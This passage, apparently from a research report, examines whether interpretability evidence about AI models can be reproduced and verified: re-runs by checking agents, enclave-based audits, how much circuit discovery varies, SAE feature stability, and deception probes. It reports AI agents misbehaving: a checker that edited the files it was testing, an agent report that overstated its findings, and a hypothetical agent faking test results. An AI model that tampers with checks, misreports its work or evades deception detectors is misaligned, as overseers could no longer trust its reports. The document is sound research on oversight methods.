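Some of the mismatched numbers may be due to random variation, as in the letters example. The agreement on conclusions may also be overstated. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did the checking, and research agents built on similar software had written 20 of the projects. Bai and colleagues noticed that the checker tended to avoid giving bad marks, and that in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to test.

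The faults are mostly mundane. In one agent-written project on how a model completes acronyms, the original correlation was 0.66 and the re-run gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report didn't mention this. A published study on removing concepts from models came without the code for its probes or its tests against attacks. Another included a notebook that would not open because its file lacked closing brackets.

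A project on uncertainty had a fault in its code, which switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. The expert who reviewed the project criticised the change of model as unjustified but missed the reason for it, which the agent found in the code. On another computer, the same script might have loaded and analysed the intended model.

Reading the report was a poor substitute for running the code. The checking agent agreed with the experts on 26% of the reproducibility items when it could see only the final report, 57% when it could read the code but not run it, and 81% when it could run it. The experts were three members of the research team, and only one of them judged each project, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. Still, METR worked from documents and answers when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, without the code access that raised agreement here.

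The experts took 3.35 hours on average to check a published project, and the agents took about one hour. The agents found 67 of the 87 faults that the experts had identified, plus 51 that the experts had missed.

Results for machine learning in general are worse. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of agents that try to reproduce published papers, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and weights. Its rate fell to 27% when it had to train the model itself and to 12% when there was no code. Some of these failures were caused by the agent rather than the paper, so the drop between the groups is more informative than the rates themselves. It suggests that a developer who withholds code makes a re-run much less likely to succeed, even if the written description seems complete.

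People also re-run safety research by hand. Lan and colleagues point to Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open replications of interpretability and other safety work in one place, but they give no success rate for it. They argue that most such checks end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where an assessor is unlikely to find them, and that researchers get little credit for doing them. To address this, they offer a shared platform for failed, partial and successful re-runs, though it has no active users yet.

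### Proving which model was analysed

All these re-runs required a checker who could load the model. If the developer keeps the weights private, its own staff must run the analysis, and the assessor needs some assurance that they ran it on the model the developer intends to release.

The easiest assurance to provide is a published hash. Before the analysis, the developer computes a hash of the weights, tokenizer and chat template with a standard function such as SHA-256 and publishes it. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash or, in practice, find a different file that produces the same one. If a dispute arises, a court or regulator with access to the files can compute the hash again and see whether they have changed. Hashing takes negligible compute even for a very large model.

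A hash alone does not prove that a result came from the hashed model. A developer could publish the hash of one model and analyse another, and an assessor without the files could not tell. An honest developer can also cause a false alarm by saving the same weights in a different format, which changes the hash.

A secure enclave can supply the missing connection. It is a sealed section of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for auditing a model inside one:

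1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and test data.
2. The enclave starts from a public software package and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, confirming which package it loaded and which keys it made.
3. The developer and the auditor each verify the attestation with the chip maker's public key. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the audit, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
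4. The enclave computes hashes of the model, code and data, then runs the audit and produces a single result.
5. The chip signs a second attestation that ties the result to those hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When the developer later offers the model to users from an enclave, the enclave checks the hash first and signs each answer. Users can then confirm that they are talking to the audited model.

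The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them.

The largest model that Schnabl and colleagues ran this way was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights compressed to four bits. Their enclave used ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. (The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares ordinary processors without an enclave to a GPU, according to its price table.) At these rates, 400 letters of 250 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total, would take 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

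The team tested only behaviour, using three standard benchmarks, but the audit code could just as well apply a probe or steer the model. Compression would be a bigger obstacle to this than price. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed one 58.9%, so the two do not compute the same thing, and a probe trained on the activations of one may not work on the other. The procedure can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that a finding about the compressed model holds for the original.

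GPUs with their own enclaves already existed in 2025, and Schnabl and colleagues expected them to cut the extra cost to about five times that of normal use. They noted that the technology did not yet work across several GPUs, which excludes any model too large for one. Everyone involved must also trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on chips from several makers makes the result more credible, but a flaw in any one maker's chips could then expose the weights.

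With a zero-knowledge proof, the assessor doesn't need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. The two sides then write the analysis as a long list of additions and multiplications. The developer performs these operations on the secret weights and computes a proof that every step was done correctly, starting from the committed weights. The assessor can verify the proof without seeing the weights, usually with far less computation than it took to produce.

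Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied this idea to audits of simple recommendation systems and image classifiers in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The same year, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving one pass over each of the 400 letters could take up to 100 hours. Schnabl and colleagues chose enclaves partly because they consider such proofs orders of magnitude slower. Proof systems also usually convert a model's numbers into whole numbers, so the computation they prove differs slightly from the one the developer's servers run.

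Either technique would have exposed the script that fell back on GPT-2 Medium, because the hash or commitment would not have matched the intended model. But they would not have caught a worse error that Bai and colleagues found in another project. An AI research agent was looking for the circuit that lets a model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When tested alone, the circuit it proposed retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent's report still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit. An enclave's signature would have shown that the −4.2% was genuine, but not that the report's conclusion was false.

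## Whether two analysts find the same circuit

A re-run keeps the first analyst's settings, but a second analyst who started from the same model and question would choose their own settings and could reach a different conclusion without making a mistake. Researchers have measured this effect most closely for circuits.

### How an analyst finds a circuit

The most studied circuit lets GPT-2 small complete the earlier sentence about John and Mary, in which John's name occurs twice, with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLP blocks, which process each token on its own. A connection runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. To find out which of the 32,491 connections matter for this task, an analyst works through these steps:

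1. Write a set of prompts with different names in the same sentence patterns.
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the clue. In "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", no name occurs twice, so nothing points to one answer.
3. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John".
4. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace what one connection carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and record how far the measure moves.
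5. Do this for every connection and average the results over all prompts.
6. Keep the connections whose average effect passes a threshold.
7. Replace everything outside this circuit and check that the model still favours the right name.

To calculate a connection's patching score, the analyst corrupts that connection and subtracts the original gap from the new one. If the gap falls from 3.0 to 2.1, the connection scores −0.9, and the analyst treats it as important. This patch removes an answer, whereas the patch in the earlier example with France and Italy brought one in. Published studies differ in which kind they use.

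Because step 4 takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt, many tools estimate the scores from gradients, which predict how the output would respond to a small change. The best-known method of this kind is edge attribution patching. A slower method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and excludes from the circuit those whose removal barely changes the output.

The analyst also chooses the replacement values in step 4, a choice known as the ablation. These can be values from a corrupted prompt, zeros, or an average over many prompts. Two analysts who differ only in this choice measure different things. Zeros remove everything the connection carries, including any information that a name should come next. An average keeps whatever is the same in all the prompts, so it removes only the information about which name comes next.

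Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny network whose workings they knew because it was compiled from a short program. One connection carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if the analyst ablates it by replacing its values with zeros, but not if the replacement values come from another input. They concluded that nobody can say which circuit is best until the analyst states the ablation and the measure.

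Miller and colleagues also retested the GPT-2 circuit for the name task. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's gap between the two names. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher figures than dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's. No two of the seven published studies they compared had used the same procedure.

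### One analysis run 15,840 ways

Mahale varied all these choices together, on GPT-2 small and the name task. The options, all taken from published work, were seven discovery methods, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four measures, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Mahale pre-registered the study, publicly recording the plan and decision rules before the main run so that the results could not influence them.

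The plan covered 18,480 specifications. One discovery method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840. No circuit passed the threshold rule in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a circuit and a claim.

The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 4%. The mean was 14%, about 45 times the overlap expected by chance for two circuits of 200 connections, so the methods do detect something about the model.

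Two different circuits could still lead to the same sentence in a report. To test this, Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act's documentation duty. The statement gives the circuit's dominant layers (early, middle or late) and its spread (sparse, moderate or distributed), and all nine combinations occurred.

The *flip rate*, F, is the probability that two different specifications drawn at random give different statements. If N specifications give each statement c a total of n_c times, then

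F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The *modal share* is the fraction of specifications that give the commonest statement. Mahale calls a claim *filable* at a tolerance α if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

Suppose six of ten specifications give "early layers", three give "late layers" and one gives "middle layers". The modal share is 0.6. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 agree, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. A tolerance of 0.2 requires a modal share of at least 0.8, so the claim fails.

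In the real grid, F was 0.732. The most common statement, with 41.1% of specifications, placed the behaviour in the early layers and spread it over many components. The second most common, with 28.5%, placed it in the late layers and in few components. The two statements contradict each other, though both describe the same model doing the same task. Vaguer wording reduced the disagreement, but not enough. Mahale tried a statement with only two possible versions, written for a person affected by an automated decision, but it still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

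An obvious remedy is to make everyone use the same setting. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain:

| What both analysts hold fixed | Pairs whose statements still differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Measure | 59.4% |
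| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Agreeing on the measure helps more than agreeing on any other setting. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably miss this, because the choice of measure accounts for only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, while the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounts for 78.8%.

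Circuit size has a much larger effect, but it results from the threshold rule and is not itself a setting. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. All 2,067 of the largest circuits led to the same statement, which at that size was almost certainly "early layers, distributed". If so, they account for two thirds of the specifications behind the most common claim. A circuit that large contains nearly a third of the model's connections, so it rules out too little to explain much.

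Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of the same sizes. Overall, the random circuits gave steadier statements, with an F of 0.677. This is another effect of size, because a random draw of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and so always produces the same statement. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits did better, with an F of 0.275 against 0.423. They did better than the random ones at every size up to 200 connections and worse between 500 and 2,000.

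The random circuits with 1,000 or more connections would pass the filing rule at any tolerance, because their modal share within each size is 1. The rule can show that a claim depends on the analyst's settings, but a claim that passes may still be uninformative.

### How far the grid can be trusted

The study is a single-author preprint that covers one small model and one task. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026, six days before the date on the paper. A published script recomputes the headline figures from the raw results, which guards against arithmetic errors but not poor design. Mahale has also pre-registered a smaller grid on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

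The discarded specifications, 52.3% of the total, are a bigger problem because they were spread unevenly across the measures. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the analyst removes the circuit, lost only 13 of its 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how much of the behaviour the circuit keeps on its own, lost 3,083. Comprehensiveness therefore makes up 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, and about three quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4% in the table. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main run but did not correct for it. F also leaves out disagreements between an analyst who finds no circuit and one who reports a circuit.

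The grid counts every specification equally, although an expert would trust some more than others. A careful analyst would not necessarily combine an option with all the rest just because it has appeared in published work. Mahale responds that a regulator should not have to decide which settings are right, and that whoever files the claim should list the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and report how far their results agree. This shifts the judgement to whoever writes the list. A developer could pass by listing settings that closely resemble one another, and a critic could make almost any claim fail by adding poor ones.

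Even a fair list could overstate the disagreement if different circuits do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a model that has read "A B C D" and later reads "A B C" should continue with "D". They kept the method and settings fixed for each model and varied only how common the words were. The circuits differed, but connections that seemed specific to one group of words, such as rare or common ones, helped almost as much with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

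To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. They also found that a common shortcut in step 7 is misleading. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the discovery method rejected. Keeping these extra connections raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

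Mahale checked whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable by comparing which prompts each pair got right. Pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits can agree by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on a random 80% of prompts will agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when circuits agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The kappa for these circuits was 0.015, and Mahale concluded that they do not do the same job.

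That answers the objection only in part. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is chance level if "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one. Circuits that fail at a task can't be used to judge whether successful ones share a mechanism. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa shows only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts.

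The two studies also used different discovery methods, with Mahale using the fast gradient methods and Bayat Makou and colleagues using ACDC. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient method on their larger models, its circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same sizes kept 79–99%. Some of the disagreement in Mahale's grid may therefore be among circuits that do the task poorly. An assessor who receives two different circuits for one behaviour should first check that each can do the task, then run each on the other's prompts. If both succeed, the analysts may have described one mechanism in two ways.

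### More than one correct explanation

Two analysts could disagree even with perfect methods and unlimited data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" use different steps but always give the same answer.

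The network was small enough for the team to list every circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced its output perfectly. Each had on average 536 ways to assign logical steps to its neurons, which makes about 45,500 explanations. Most of them are incompatible, yet all pass the field's usual tests. Statisticians call a problem like this *non-identifiable*, because no amount of evidence can single out one answer.

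The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, though the decline stopped at about four. Language models learn many tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check.

The team also asks whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use whichever circuit is convenient. This works for XOR because there are only four combinations of inputs, and the 85 circuits agree on all of them. In a language model, two circuits that look equivalent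 may give different outputs on a prompt nobody has tried.

### Noise in the scores

Some disagreement between analysts is ordinary sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) points out that a connection's patching score, which measures its importance, changes from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean for exact scores, and often exceeded the mean for gradient estimates. The analyst averages these scores over a limited set of prompts and then applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average can add or remove a connection.

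To see how much this affects the result, they used the bootstrap: they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each. The circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest that analysts call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 such draws. An assessor with access to the model could run this check without knowing which settings are correct.

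Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave 28. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 8.6%. The difference in size explains part of this, since the overlap could not have exceeded 36% even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. But each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts, so the usual test gives no reason to prefer either. We would expect such results if circuits in a language model were non-identifiable, but the team warns that unstable results do not prove this, because noise can also produce them.

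Better methods can remove some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how the leading gradient method calculates its scores. That method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. The new version multiplies each gradient by the activation's change in that step, so a gradient counts for more where the activation changes more. They ran both versions on four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from a larger set. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the new version's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the old version's, and often more.

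A better score did not help when the wording of the prompts changed. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to singular or plural nouns, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. One patch, taken from one sentence to encourage plural verbs, encouraged singular verbs in another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

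Méloux, Portet and Peyrard had found a much higher overlap, about 80%, when they paraphrased prompts. However, they did not paraphrase the verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole sets of prompts. Averaging can hide differences between the circuits for different sentence patterns, so an assessor should ask which patterns were used to find a circuit and whether it works on each of them separately.

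### Larger models and consensus circuits

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Mahale's grid on a larger model. Existing studies vary only one or a few choices at a time, and they suggest that agreement on the exact connections gets worse with scale. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an extraction with fresh words of similar frequency, the circuits overlapped by 80% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and by 39% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Chance explains only part of this drop. It would produce an overlap of about 18% in the smaller model, whose circuits contain almost a third of its connections, and about 1% in the larger model, whose circuits contain about 3%. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard likewise found that circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small.

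The same problem affects attribution graphs, such as the one Anthropic used to explain Opus 4.6's answer of 491. A full graph is too large to read, so the analyst prunes it. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned graphs for short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B in nine ways each. The pruned versions of each graph overlapped by 33% and 35% on average for the two models. Real analysts would probably agree more than this, because Parekh chose the nine settings to differ from one another.

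Parekh proposes keeping only the connections that survive every pruning. This consensus circuit was about one-fortieth the size of all nine results combined. In a patching test on 20 prompts, its components shifted the output towards a different answer 57% as far as the components of the combined results did, compared with 20% for randomly chosen ones. The extra prunings added 5.5% to the time for a single analysis, since building the graph takes most of the time. An assessor with the full graph behind the 491 answer could use the same technique to check whether the path from the question to "491" depends on one cut-off.

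Agreement alone does not make a circuit informative, however. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent across a task, but removing them hurt performance on other tasks as much as on the task they were supposed to explain. Removing the neuron circuits hurt performance on their own task far more than on any other, but few neurons recurred across the task. Circuits built from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like the neuron circuits. Analysts who agree on a circuit therefore still have to remove it and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

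## Whether retraining the tool gives the same features and detectors

An attribution graph built from SAE features, like the one that traced Opus 4.6's answer of 491, depends on a trained dictionary of features. A second team with the same model and texts would train its own dictionary from a different random start. If the two dictionaries contain different features, one team may correctly report that "the deception feature stayed inactive" while the other has no such feature to check.

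### What SAE training rewards

Let x be the list of activations at one token. The SAE computes an amount for every feature, f, and then rebuilds the activations from those amounts:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder weights, W_enc, set what each feature responds to, and σ turns negative amounts into zero. Each column of W_dec, the decoder, is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations. The b terms are fixed offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss, averaged over millions or billions of tokens:

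loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. S(f) measures how heavily the SAE uses its features, usually by summing the feature activations, and λ sets how strongly that use is penalized. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and people could not interpret the result. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

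This loss is low when a dictionary rebuilds the model's activations accurately with a small sparsity penalty, and different dictionaries can do equally well. Suppose a model stores the hour as a hand on a clock face, and all twelve hours are equally common. One dictionary has features pointing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another has them at 2, 6 and 10. Both can rebuild every hour exactly from at most two features, with the same average penalty. But only the second has a feature for 2 o'clock. The first builds that hour from equal amounts of its "12" and "4" features.

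Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, argue that the differences they found arise because the loss has many separate low points when there are thousands of features, and the random start determines which one training reaches.

### How many features come back

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers compare features from two dictionaries by their directions. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Features that point to 12 and 2 o'clock on a clock face have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A matching algorithm then pairs each feature with one in the other dictionary to maximize the total similarity.

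Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. They matched features between the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. About 35% of the features in one Pythia SAE had no counterpart in any of eight others trained with different seeds. Larger dictionaries and larger k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

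Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much higher consistency is possible. Their score for two dictionaries A and A′ with n features each is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching M:

PW-MCC = (1/n) max_M Σ |aᵢ · a′ⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ⱼ‖)

where the sum runs over the matched pairs of decoder directions. If three pairs have cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.47, the score is 0.80, although Paulo and Belrose would count at most two of the three as shared. A high average can therefore coexist with many features that have no counterpart.

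Song and colleagues trained three SAEs of each type on 500 million tokens, with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, and reported the settings that scored best:

| SAE type | How it limits the features in use | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest amounts per token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest amounts across a batch of tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a feature is on and by how much | 0.74 | 0.70 |
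| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Also makes smaller parts of the dictionary work alone | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | Changes the form of the price during training | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | Learns a cut-off for each feature | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | Charges for the sum of the amounts | 0.47 | 0.57 |

They also give a theorem under which TopK SAEs must agree, apart from the order and scale of their features. But it requires k × C(d, k)² suitable examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For their best Pythia setting, with k = 20 and d = 16,384, that is about 10¹³³ examples. The theorem therefore shows that agreement is possible in principle, but it is little help in predicting whether SAEs trained in practice will agree.

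Other studies found the opposite. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs on GPT-2 shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For standard SAEs, these figures were 76–81% and less than 1%, but the standard SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

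Differences in scoring probably explain part of this conflict. Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, and their standard SAEs had many features that were almost never active, which lowered the score. An assessor who receives a single consistency score needs to know the matching rule and whether the score includes such features.

Rare features reappear least often when an SAE is retrained. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. This is a problem for safety work because a feature for something like an agent concealing a failed test is likely to be rare.

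Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features barely affected the rebuilt activations or GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The labels of unstable features mostly described fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. As a group, these features also covered much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next. However, a feature that has little effect on average text may still matter in the few cases that concern an assessor.

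### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Training on more data makes an SAE's features more reproducible, but an SAE can do well on the usual quality tests with far less data than its features need to become stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The comparison used BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features in the main version. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations only modestly worse than the reference did, but only 2% of its features matched the reference under the rule that Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

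Even these shares may be too high. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random start. A similar problem affects Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed, so earlier work that successfully matched its features across layers may have depended on that shared seed.

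In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights to sparse autoencoder training. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also left most of the dictionary dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 features live in one case. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test a smaller dictionary without the penalty.

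Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained new SAEs starting from them. The new SAEs were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as before. This looks like the better remedy for common concepts, but selecting for recurrence may discard the rare features an assessor wants.

### When a "deception" feature stays inactive

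One reason a label can be too broad is *feature absorption*, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with L that doesn't activate on "lion" because a separate feature for that word does.

The sparsity penalty in the loss encourages this. Suppose a coding agent fakes its test results, and its activations contain two directions at right angles, each of length 1, for deception and for test results. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "faked test results" feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The general "deception" feature remains useful for other lies but stays inactive while the agent cheats. An assessor who is told only that this feature was inactive would wrongly conclude that the agent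 was not being deceptive.

Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. In one standard SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate was 4.1% with 5 million tokens, 2.1% with 50 million and 5.3% with 500 million.

Lan and colleagues advise auditors to check a feature's recall, the share of known cases in which it is active. Suppose a "deception" feature is active in 60 of 100 transcripts known to be deceptive and in 5 of 100 honest ones. If one transcript in ten is deceptive, finding the feature inactive lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 4.5%, which is useful evidence but far from enough to rule deception out. The analyst can also remove the feature and see whether the model still deceives. If it does, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that other, redundant features may express the same concept.

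Labels are a separate problem, because the same feature can get different labels depending on which example texts are used. Usually, one language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a description, and another tests how well the description predicts activity on new texts. For a feature that responds to characters keeping secrets in fiction, the first model might write "deception" if its examples came from detective novels, and "mystery stories" if it saw other examples. The feature would be inactive in a coding task under either label, but an assessor who saw the label "deception" could mistake that inactivity for evidence of honesty.

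Retraining the SAE adds to the uncertainty. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. A high-scoring label also does not show that a feature will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and some labels still scored well although few features recurred across seeds.

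Readers may not catch such errors. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had an AI auditor write reports on policy texts using labelled SAE features and other internal evidence. The auditor cited 93.2% of the SAE entries it received, and 95.9% when Yoo had secretly swapped in entries from a different case.

### Probes and steering directions

Simple probes depend much less on the seed. A standard probe gives the score

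p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w is a direction and b an offset that training fits to labelled examples. With the usual charge for large weights, its loss has a single lowest point, so every seed leads to the same probe if the examples, layer and settings stay the same. A probe with hidden layers of its own loses this guarantee.

Changing the examples does change the probe. Suppose an analyst subtracts the average activations for n true statements from the average for n lies, in 3,000 dimensions. The true averages are 10 apart, and single texts scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Two analysts with separate examples would get directions with a cosine of roughly

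10² / (10² + 2 × 3,000/n)

This is about 0.63 for 100 examples of each kind and 0.94 for 1,000. At 100 examples, the two directions would fail the 0.7 rule, but both would correctly classify more than 99.9% of new texts of the same kind. On a different kind of text, the accidental part of each direction could matter more, and the probes could classify the same text differently. Real activations scatter less evenly, so these figures only illustrate why an assessor should compare the probes' classifications of new material as well as their directions.

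If an analyst trains a probe on each of 30 layers and reports only the best accuracy, that figure will be inflated, just as it would be if they reported the best of several training runs. To avoid this, the analyst can score the chosen probe on examples that weren't used to train or select it.

Steering directions made from pairs of prompts also depend on the examples used. Of Anthropic's four directions for test awareness in Opus 4.6, only one clearly changed the model's behaviour. Directions taken from SAE features depend on the SAE's random seed too, and their labels poorly predict their effects. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with labelled features and used another model to judge whether the text moved towards the label. It did in 6.3% of attempts with an ordinary SAE and 13.0% with their stabilised one. The 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no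 valid label. It would be 8% if all of those had counted as failures.

When the analyst can name a concept in advance, a probe on the raw activations therefore seems safer. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large comparison in which probes built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations. SAEs remain more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### After further training

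The seed studies hold the language model fixed, but developers often train a model further after building a detector. This changes the model's activations but not the detector.

Suppose a probe's raw scores average +2 on lies and −2 on honest answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe raises an alarm when a score is above 0. It catches 97.7% of lies. If further training lowers every score by 1.5, it catches only 69%. The scores still separate lies from honest answers as well as before, so a test that measures only how the scores rank would show no loss. False alarms would almost disappear, and the new model would appear more honest.

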